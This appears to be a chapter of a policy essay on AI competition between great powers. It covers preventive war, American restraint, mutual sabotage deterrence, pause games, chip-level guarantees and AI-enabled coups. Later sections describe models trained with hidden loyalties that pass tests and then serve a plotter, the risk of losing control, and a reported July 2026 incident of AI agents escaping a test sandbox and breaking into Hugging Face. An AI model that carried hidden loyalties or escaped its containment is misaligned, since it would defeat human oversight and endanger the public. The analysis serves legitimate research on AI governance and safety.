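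The United States had an even bigger lead to protect after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech proposing to start a war for the sake of peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether he had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment, but his administration rejected preventive war the next year.

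The model's prediction is wrong here if America's chance of winning was about to fall from 90% to 40%. In the model, America would then have attacked even with c at 5, because fighting would be worth 4 and waiting at most 1. Perhaps 90% is too high, since America had few bombs in the first years and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. Many American officials also thought it would be wrong to start such a war, and the model has no term for that. Stalin, on the weak side of the monopoly, didn't attack either, but sent spies and built his own bomb.

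The prospect of a Chinese bomb worried Washington too. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviets would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack, and a month before China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. In 1969, after deadly clashes on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites, but the Soviets never attacked them.

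Before nuclear weapons, great powers were more willing to risk attacking a rival before it grew stronger. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war that summer, but people who helped start the war certainly felt it.

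These cases mostly support Burdette and Demelash. States have attacked weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons, and Israel, which already had them, was trying to stop others from getting them. No state has launched a preventive war against a nuclear-armed great power. But a rival's first bomb never threatened to leave other nuclear powers defenceless. Johnson could accept a Chinese bomb because America could still retaliate. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would face a worse choice than he did, and the history of nuclear weapons would be less reassuring.

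### How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI

American leaders often talk as if the AI race will have one winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

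Chinese officials seem to have been calmer. Mazarr wrote early in 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Beijing still estimates that p2 is close to p1 and has little reason to attack.

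That could be changing. Gunitsky (2026) notes in *We're all going to die?* that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from their test environments. OpenAI's agents had done that in July. A security minister has his own reasons for stressing foreign threats, and a warning about hacked infrastructure is far from a plan to bomb data centres. Still, officials in Beijing can have these fears without believing in superintelligence.

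Rivals may not be much reassured that American companies, rather than the government, build the models. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. American officials who call for national dominance presumably strengthen that impression.

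### Restraint

Suppose a government is considering a preventive attack. In the deterrence inequality, qr is the chance that the leading power will crush it later even if it holds back, and qa is its chance of being crushed if it attacks. The closer qr gets to qa, the less reason the government has to hold back.

Patell and Guest explore how the United States could lower qr through restraint, by showing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival even if it could. They consider this plausible enough to weigh against the alternatives, but don't claim it is the best way to avoid a war. The purpose of restraint would be to make America safer, not to do China a favour. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

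The obvious first step is for the American government to promise publicly that it won't dominate the world. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If breaking the promise would lose the aggressive government 30 in reputation, it will make the promise, break it once it is strong enough, and still gain 70. Rivals know this, so the promise doesn't help them tell which kind of government they face. The loss in reputation would have to be at least 100 to hold an aggressive government back.

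Spending money up front to look peaceful works even less well. The money is gone whatever the government does later, so spending it doesn't make aggression less attractive. An aggressive government also has more to gain from avoiding an early war, because it hopes to dominate the world afterwards, so it would be at least as willing to pay as a peaceful one.

Powerful AI weakens ordinary signals in two ways. Patell and Guest call the first the *power-shift problem*: a fine that would hurt today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and a state that no longer needs allies or trade may not care about its reputation. The second is that good behaviour now is weak evidence of what a government would do once nobody could stop it.

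The *type-shift problem* is that the government may change. Voters can replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, and the same president may become more aggressive as domination gets easier. Even a sincere promise may therefore do little to reassure a rival that must also deal with future administrations.

Governments could reduce both problems by making aggression impossible rather than just discouraging it, through what Patell and Guest call *foreclosure guarantees*. For example, an AI developer might build models that lack the skills to design devastating new weapons, or that refuse to help threaten another country's survival, even if the president asks. But people can still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would also need proof that America had no secret unrestricted models, that nobody had removed the restrictions from the known ones, and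 that those models wouldn't help build unrestricted successors. And an AI that only did harmless science could still discover something the military could use.

Some measures could start sooner. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a bigger say over first strikes, but the details would matter. One past bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

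Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative devices, such as having the United States put something valuable in *escrow*, where a third party holds it and returns it only if America keeps its word. They suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked a rival. America could try to take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike two countries at once. It is also hard to decide how many chips would be enough, because America could gain more by attacking as AI becomes more powerful.

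*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler proposed them in 1987. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since rivals would otherwise worry about the remaining weapons. They would also have to be hard to fool, because their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler version would stop a weapon from working inside another country's borders, so the weapon would only need to detect its own location.

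The third device would automatically lock or destroy some of America's assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the country launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a false alarm, or evidence forged by an enemy, could disable the defences of a country that had not attacked anyone.

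Patell and Guest admit that no American government is likely to accept devices like these soon. They also admit that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that was sure America would both get a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it.

Real rivals are less certain than that. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to destroy them. In the earlier model, fighting now was worth 3. If waiting either gets the rival crushed or leaves it in the position it has today, waiting is better as long as the risk of being crushed is below about 26%. If Chinese leaders think there is a 70% chance that the advantage is possible, a 70% chance that America gets it and an 80% chance that America uses it against them, the overall risk is about 39%, and they attack. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 50%, the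 risk falls below 25%, and they wait. In this example, America can prevent an attack by making Chinese leaders somewhat less sure that it would destroy them, even if they still don't trust it.

America's restraint may not need to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years only has to believe that America will leave it alone until then.

Mazarr would have the United States and China both promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doubts that promises alone would be enough, so he would also spread out and protect data centres to make an attack less likely to work. RAND has published a similar strategy, "AGI Rideout", that relies on making the AI industry more resilient. This lowers p instead of qr. However, a worried rival might strike before the protection is finished.

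Measures meant to reassure rivals can also alarm them. If the Pentagon announced strict new oversight of weapons invented by AI, rivals might conclude that it would soon have such weapons. Delaney sees the same problem with openness about AI progress in general. Openness would help governments agree on their relative strength, but a government that learned how far behind it had fallen might be more tempted to attack.

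## One AI power or several

A country that fears being at the mercy of a dominant AI power might feel safer if nobody could become one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), their plan for mutual threats of sabotage, would keep several AI powers roughly equal in power. They expect governments to make such threats whether or not anyone advises it, but want to make the result more orderly.

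### How mutual sabotage would work

Suppose Chinese leaders are worried about an American AI project. They first have to find out what it is doing, using hackers, informants and satellite pictures of data centres, and then judge whether it could lead to American dominance. The clearest warning sign would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation builds the next. That could turn a small lead into a decisive one, or leave the Americans unable to control what they had built, which would threaten China too.

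If China decides that the American project is too dangerous, it threatens sabotage. If the United States carries on, Chinese hackers might quietly corrupt a training run. China could then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The United States could back down at any point. It could also do all of this to a Chinese project. In the deterrence inequality, sabotage mainly lowers p, the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, so MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial.

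The two governments also have to stop the sabotage from turning into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to agree on an escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a corrupted training run for the start of an invasion. The governments would keep discussing which kinds of project they would attack. They would build data centres far from cities, and avoid protecting the centres so well that only missiles could stop the work inside. Eventually they would let each other inspect these sites, perhaps using AI inspectors that could check for violations without revealing trade secrets.

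IAPS points out that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose giving AI companies the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that took this position would deliberately leave some of its most valuable property exposed. That is hard to reconcile with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, because the gap in skill between a terrorist group's hackers and Chinese intelligence may shrink as AI improves ordinary hackers.

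### Where to draw the line

Governments can attack the right project only if they know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that finding this out is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and they think MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can usually see it coming, but AI improves in small steps, so a country can cross almost any line gradually. It might also hide its data centres, and even a rival that found them might not know how dangerous the models inside were.

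Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an intelligence recursion is a useful red line, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one anyway. American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid.

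Vague threats probably work better against sudden, extreme acts than against gradual ones. Shutting down another country's power grid is a deliberate act, but a company could drift into an intelligence recursion by handing a little more of its research to AI every month. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for one. If they are right, ordinary business plans would cross the line. A foreign government would then have to work out whether the company wanted to beat its competitors or help its country dominate the world, though it might not care which.

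David Abecassis raises two more problems in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. One is that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those forecasts prove wrong.

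The other problem is that the threat of sabotage and inspections may each depend on the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is believable only if a state can see when a rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to see that. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with spying and small attacks, and building up to inspections later. That order is plausible, but it means states would rely on sabotage most early on, when they knew least about each other.

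Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge an algorithm. But countries would then give up many benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Companies can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere, so sabotage may only delay a project. Developers also watch their training runs closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but he never saw this stop AI development. Mazarr thinks a serious attempt would require hitting hundreds of targets in the other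 country, which neither side could do without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile than this. The biggest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a company could otherwise spend on getting ahead.

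Delaying a rival may change less than either side hopes. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China delays it by eight months without being delayed itself. China is now two months ahead, so Washington has the same reason to sabotage China. If they keep delaying each other by equal amounts, both take longer but the leader stays in front. A slower race still gives researchers more time to make AI safe, and Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want MAIM to give states a few years to set up something more stable. MAIM probably can't last much longer than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms and chips to make giant data centres unnecessary eventually, and sabotage would then have no obvious target.

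The amount a government stands to gain from dominance may be an even bigger problem. Suppose a government values a stable balance with its rivals at 100 and dominance at 200, and has a 60% chance of achieving dominance if nobody interferes. Racing for dominance is worth 120, so it races. If sabotage cuts its chance to 15%, racing is worth only 30, and it stops. But if it values dominance at 1,000, racing is worth 150 despite the sabotage, and its rivals would have to cut its chance below 10% to deter it. The more complete the power superintelligence seems to offer, the more reliable sabotage has to be. An ordinary government can therefore become as hard to deter as the fanatics in the earlier examples.

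Leaders may be more cautious than this calculation suggests. Abecassis says a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the gamble looks good on average. If it doesn't, their rivals would have to threaten something besides the AI project. That would be deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection in a RAND critique. They argued that a country loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because threats could steer the country towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If it ignored every warning, other states would also know that it was hostile. That would remove some uncertainty, but leaders are most tempted to start a war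 when they are sure that an enemy is about to dominate them.

### Self-defence or blackmail

The RAND critique also calls threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to gain total power over everyone else is coercive, and that stopping it is self-defence. Their answer is reasonable if a government is trying to dominate the world. But people who want democracies to stay ahead in AI usually see that lead as defensive too, so each side could believe it was defending itself against the other's attack.

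Mazarr and his colleagues fear that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's rules would reduce it. They have a good case if the only alternative is a race with no rules, but Mazarr suggests another, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the mutual promises and protected data centres described earlier, both countries would keep up in AI, watch each other closely, and prepare the rest of society to survive an attack.

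The threat of sabotage may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same nuclear threat to show that vague red lines work. If it protects the American power grid, it presumably gives American data centres some protection too, which would make MAIM harder to carry out.

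Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, since a project that keeps failing is unattractive whoever sabotaged it. But a state that hides its role can't offer to stop in return for a concession, and the victim may blame someone else. According to IAPS, Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because Russia can't compete in AI. If Russian agents blew up a data centre in Texas and Washington blamed Beijing, the two leading AI powers could end up fighting over Russia's attack.

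In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Less than six months later the United States and Iran were at war. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but both of the main countries in a MAIM balance would have them.

MAIM also needs an offer to go with the threat. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. In his review for IAPS, Delaney expects China to be willing to limit its own development in exchange, which would make it easier for Washington to back down. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if America alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that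 the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. These estimates are one informed person's guesses, but someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt that MAIM will happen.

The main disagreement is over whether AI projects should be easy or hard to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, side with Mazarr in favouring projects that are hard to attack, and draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Because both superpowers had a second-strike capability, neither had to fire first for fear of losing its missiles. But an AI project, unlike a missile, might become more powerful while it is protected. If AI improves gradually, protecting data centres makes a surprise attack less tempting, but if AI could leap ahead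 in a few months, that protection would shield a country trying to dominate the rest.

### When countries would rather pause

Countries might not need sabotage if they feared superintelligence enough to stop racing to build it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out how frightened countries would have to be. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means slowing down to make the technology safe, so a state that pauses can still be first to build superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states equally. Winning and keeping control is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

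Let L be the harm from losing control. A state prefers to pause, provided that its rival pauses too, when

L ≥ (W/0.15)·(1 − e^−b)·(1 − P) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and b measures how much racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. If the rival races, the state prefers to pause only when

L ≥ (0.85·W/0.15)·(e^b − 1)·(1 − P) − 1

Suppose the two are equally strong (P = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and b is 1.5, as in the paper's main example. Both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so diplomacy and inspections could decide the outcome. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a balance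 that limits how much the winner gains could make a pause easier to agree on.

Even if the leading state pauses, its rival may race. Suppose the stronger state has an 88% chance of winning when both race or both pause, and L is 2. The stronger state then prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

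The model covers only two states that choose once and agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to reach with more players, which counts against spreading advanced AI among many governments. They also argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But a government gives up little by signing a declaration, and one that takes the danger seriously may still think its rival doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating.

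### Chips that enforce a balance

Countries might be able to detect and stop cheats without using bombs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore putting an extra processor in a sealed case with each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip was doing, or block it from doing forbidden work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would disable itself.

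States could use such chips to limit the size of the models they train. The limit would be fairly easy to check, but developers would keep finding better algorithms, and the country with the most chips could use those chips to find more. States could also agree to share their best models. The chips would let another country run a model in private without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

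A third option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI by refusing to renew the licences its chips need. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of MAIM. They don't expect states to use the veto often, but it would give a country falling behind some bargaining power. It would give the same power to fanatics who took over one of the governments. They could threaten to switch off systems that other countries relied on for medicine or defence, unless the agreement exempted those systems.

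A country in the lead would rather make what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It would promise not to build anything that threatens other countries' survival, such as a way to disarm their nuclear forces, but would otherwise keep developing AI. Its rivals have good reason to hold out for a balance, because if they accepted the promise and the leader later invented a weapon nobody had thought to ban, they would be too far behind to do much about it. The rivals have the most leverage early, when the leader has the least reason to think it needs a deal.

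Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Each bloc could supply its own guard processor, and the device would shut down if the two disagreed. Testers could take random devices apart, but checking one in a thousand would give them only a 63% chance of finding any of 1,000 tampered devices. With 100 tampered devices, the chance would be under 10%, and a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping a huge secret training project than at stopping theft. Countries would also have to account for the powerful chips they already own, which don't have guard processors.

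### What a balance does about fanatics

Even if a balance of power prevented war between the leading powers, fanatics might one day control any one of them. Suppose each power has a 1% chance per year of falling to leaders whom no threat can deter. With ten powers whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one falls in a given year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

That argument for having only one power weakens over time, because a 1% annual risk adds up. Over 50 years, the single power has a 1 − 0.99^50 chance of falling, or about 40%, and then nobody is left to resist it. Over the same period, at least one of the ten will almost certainly fall, but the other nine may be able to stop it.

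Comparing the two arrangements also requires an estimate of the harm. Suppose the fall of the single power would do 1,000 units of harm, including all its consequences. With a 1% chance of falling each year, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units per year. If one of ten powers falls, suppose the others either contain it, with 20 units of harm, perhaps from a regional war, or fail to contain it and suffer the full 1,000. If they have a 95% chance of containing it, each fall does 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69 units of harm on average. Ten powers produce an average of one fall every ten years, so the expected harm is 6.9 units per year, less than with a single power. If the chance of containment is 80%, each fall does 216 units of harm on average and the expected harm is 21.6 units per year, more than twice that of a single power.

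The two arrangements are equally bad when the chance of containment is about 92%. With three powers instead of ten, the break-even chance drops to about 68% because there are fewer falls to contain, but only two powers are left to contain them.

The chance of containing a fallen power depends mostly on its weapons. An alliance destroyed Nazi Germany, though only after tens of millions of people had died. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, after they had killed well over a million Cambodians. Neither regime had nuclear weapons. Invading a fallen power that has them could cause the catastrophe the invasion was meant to prevent, so the other powers would have to rely on blockades, sabotage and missile defences. An engineered disease would be harder still to keep out, and even well-meaning governments would be little help if none of them had stockpiled masks.

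The ten risks aren't fully independent, since fanatical movements spread. Fascists took inspiration from one another across Europe in the 1920s and 1930s. If fanatics tend to take over the powers together, the chance that at least one is taken over in a given year is lower than 10%, but fewer of the others will still be free of fanatics when it happens.

The 1% is also a guess, and probably a high one for leaders whom nothing can deter. Even Stalin and Mao avoided all-out war with the United States, although Mao's troops fought American ones in Korea. At 0.1% a year, the single power's risk of getting such a leader over 50 years falls to about 5%, and the risk that at least one of ten powers gets one falls to about 39%. There is also no reason to think the risk would be the same for every arrangement. A single world power would have no foreign enemy to blame for its problems, but would-be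 tyrants would have more to gain from seizing it than from seizing any earlier state.

### Dominance, balance or wide distribution

A third possibility is to let nearly everyone have AI close to the best available. The table compares this with the other two arrangements.

| Danger | One dominant power | A few balanced powers | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | One government can control dangerous tools everywhere, but one leak or blind spot affects everyone | A few governments can cooperate, but terrorists need only the weakest controls among them | Many more attackers get strong AI, and so do defenders |
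| Fanatical states | It can stop most of them, but nobody can stop it | The other powers may contain one, at the risk of a major war | There are more of them, each with many possible opponents |
| War between leaders | Very unlikely once dominance is secure, but a serious risk on the way there | The main danger, especially if one power might suddenly pull ahead | No single leader to fear, but many more disputes and smaller wars |
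| Tyranny | Could be worldwide and permanent | Could last within one bloc, with rivals outside it | Harder to impose on the world, but local tyrants get better tools |

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a well-known case for spreading power in 1981, arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful because governments that have them become careful. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces, like other organisations, have accidents and ignore orders, so more nuclear states would mean more chances for something to go wrong. Sagan's worry applies even more to AI, because models are much easier to copy than bombs. If Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual is right, wide distribution would put strong AI within reach of thousands of people willing to destroy civilisation.

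Adding powers also adds pairs that could go to war. Two powers form one pair, five form 10, and ten form 45. MAIM gets harder too, because each of ten powers has to watch nine others and guess which of them was behind the latest sabotage. A balance of two or three powers avoids much of this, but everyone else then depends on a few governments that might agree to divide the world between them.

Different technologies could have different arrangements. Everyone could get AI that finds flaws in software or monitors sewage for new diseases, while a few governments jointly controlled models that could help design a pathogen. Inspections could keep any of those governments from building weapons that could disarm the others. This mix would suit the dangers better than any single column of the table. It would be much easier to arrange if these abilities came in separate products, but one general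 model may have them all. Developers would then have to remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing the model, or restrict the whole model and lose some of its benefits for defence.

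## Who controls the deterrent

A system that can find and stop any attacker can also find and stop any opponent of the people who run it. People planning to release a disease and people planning a general strike both recruit members, raise money and try to limit what the police learn. The system's operators decide which group it targets. Concentrating AI to prevent catastrophes therefore gives people inside the country a strong reason to seize control of it, and Amadori and colleagues note that a state that wins an AI race may not stay stable internally.

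### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a coup in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). In the first, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that is personally loyal to the leader. The leader can do this openly. A president might say that terrorists leave no time for debate, so the new systems have to obey the president at once. Every step could look legal until the president orders the systems to arrest the opposition.

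The second route is a hidden loyalty. Someone who can influence a model's training, such as a company executive or a foreign spy, might make it behave normally in every test and then serve them at a crucial moment. The army would install the model without knowing about the loyalty. Developers use models to help build later ones, so a hidden loyalty could spread from one generation to the next. It wouldn't have to reach the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a capital because the other soldiers thought the coup had already succeeded.

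The third route is exclusive access. A small group inside a company or government might have AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before outsiders know it exists. This becomes more likely if AI speeds up AI research, because a company's internal models could then get far ahead of the ones it sells.

A good deterrent against fanatics makes all three routes easier. It has to act quickly, which favours systems that execute every order. The secrecy that keeps plotters from learning how to evade the system also keeps voters from learning what it does. And keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists leaves them with a few people.

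### People who can refuse

Every ruler so far has needed other people's help. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many of their conscripts heard de Gaulle on transistor radios telling them not to obey the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed.

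In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and foreign occupiers. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because soldiers and police were more willing to change sides. Robots in those roles might not change sides, however large the protests.

Human refusal is an unreliable check on power. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and found other commanders, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. But a coup is harder when it needs many people. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 99% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If AI cuts the number to ten, the chance rises to about 90%.

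AI systems could refuse orders too, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. If there is a 10% chance that someone has trained the model to obey, there is roughly a 10% chance that the whole force obeys.

### Why such a government might last

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) what could make totalitarian rule permanent. Revolts have rarely ended it. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments softened afterwards because their successors believed in the system less, and partly because those successors could see that people in freer countries lived better. Caplan therefore worried about technology that would solve the succession problem, and about a world government that would leave no freer country for comparison.

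He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much of his worry depends on such a government having no outside rival.

Caplan was writing before modern AI, which could solve the succession problem more directly. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly for millions of years. A ruler could then be succeeded by an AI system with the same goals. The ruler could store the goals digitally, keep many copies, and have AI systems check one another against the original. If one system drifted, the others could restore it.

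AI would entrench a regime mostly by removing the ways it could end. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, from a revolt, a split among its leaders or a bad succession. It has a 64% chance of falling within 50 years. If AI cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance drops to about 5%, and the regime has a 61% chance of lasting 500 years.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this would be technically possible if no outside power intervened. A ruler might also be reluctant to fix his goals forever, since people change their minds. But someone who is certain of a cause has much less reason to hesitate, so fanatics are the people most likely to want such a system.

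### Fanatics at the controls

Fanatics may also try harder than most people to take power. Politicians find it much harder to accept losing an election to people they consider evil than to people they consider merely wrong. Lenin, Mao and Khomeini all came to power through revolutions. Hitler attempted a coup in 1923 and failed. He later became chancellor legally and destroyed German democracy from inside, with a great deal of violence.

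Even a moderate difference in willingness to seize power could matter. Suppose 5% of the people with a realistic chance of seizing a powerful AI system are fanatics, and they are four times as likely as the others to try. They would then make about 17% of the attempts. If they were also twice as likely to succeed, because their followers are more disciplined, they would make up about 30% of those who succeed.

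The kind of person the deterrent was built to stop could end up controlling it. Anyone trying to overthrow that ruler would then have a chance of success (p) close to zero. If the ruler persecuted people for their religion or ethnicity, those people would face punishment whether or not they resisted, but with p that low they still couldn't do much.

A greedy ruler could also do enormous harm, as Leopold II did in the Congo. But he might be satisfied with money and safety, and have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to him. A fanatic may want to punish those people for their beliefs.

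### Why the worst case may not happen

The strongest AI companies are in the United States, and the governments most clearly run by fanatics are far behind. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan together produce less than 1% of the world's output. They might steal a model, but they lack the chips to run it on a large scale. This is good evidence that such a state is unlikely to build the deterrent. It is much weaker evidence against a coup in the country that does build it, which is where all three routes start.

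Fanatics also make bad decisions because they reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. The Nazis drove out many of Germany's best physicists, and some of those physicists helped the Allies build the atomic bomb. Hitler declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, while already fighting Britain and the Soviet Union. Fanatics are also poor allies because each group tends to regard the others as enemies. Hitler broke his pact with Stalin within two years.

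But these weaknesses take time to have an effect. Nazi Germany lost only after six years of war, whereas a coup may need only a few days of good judgement. Stalin's government built nuclear weapons by letting its physicists ignore some of its ideology. Fanatics with AI advisers might make fewer mistakes, if they took the advice.

The best historical argument for optimism is that institutions have coped with dangerous technologies before. No one has used nuclear weapons to seize power at home. When generals took Algiers in 1961, France had a nuclear device in the Sahara awaiting a test. It exploded the device during the revolt, perhaps partly to keep it away from the generals. American presidents have kept civilian control of a huge arsenal for 80 years.

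Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for running a country. A dictator can't use one to find a dissident or to replace a policeman who refuses to shoot, but AI might do both. The record of secret police forces is probably a closer comparison for AI, and it is much worse than the record of nuclear weapons.

### If nobody controls it

A leader who used AI to take power might lose that power to the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize control, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. The soldiers who might have stopped the coup could also have helped stop a rogue AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "extinction doctrine", that expects people to lose control of superintelligence even if no one attempts a coup.

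For now, evidence about this has to come from weaker systems. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, many of its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this was done by an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

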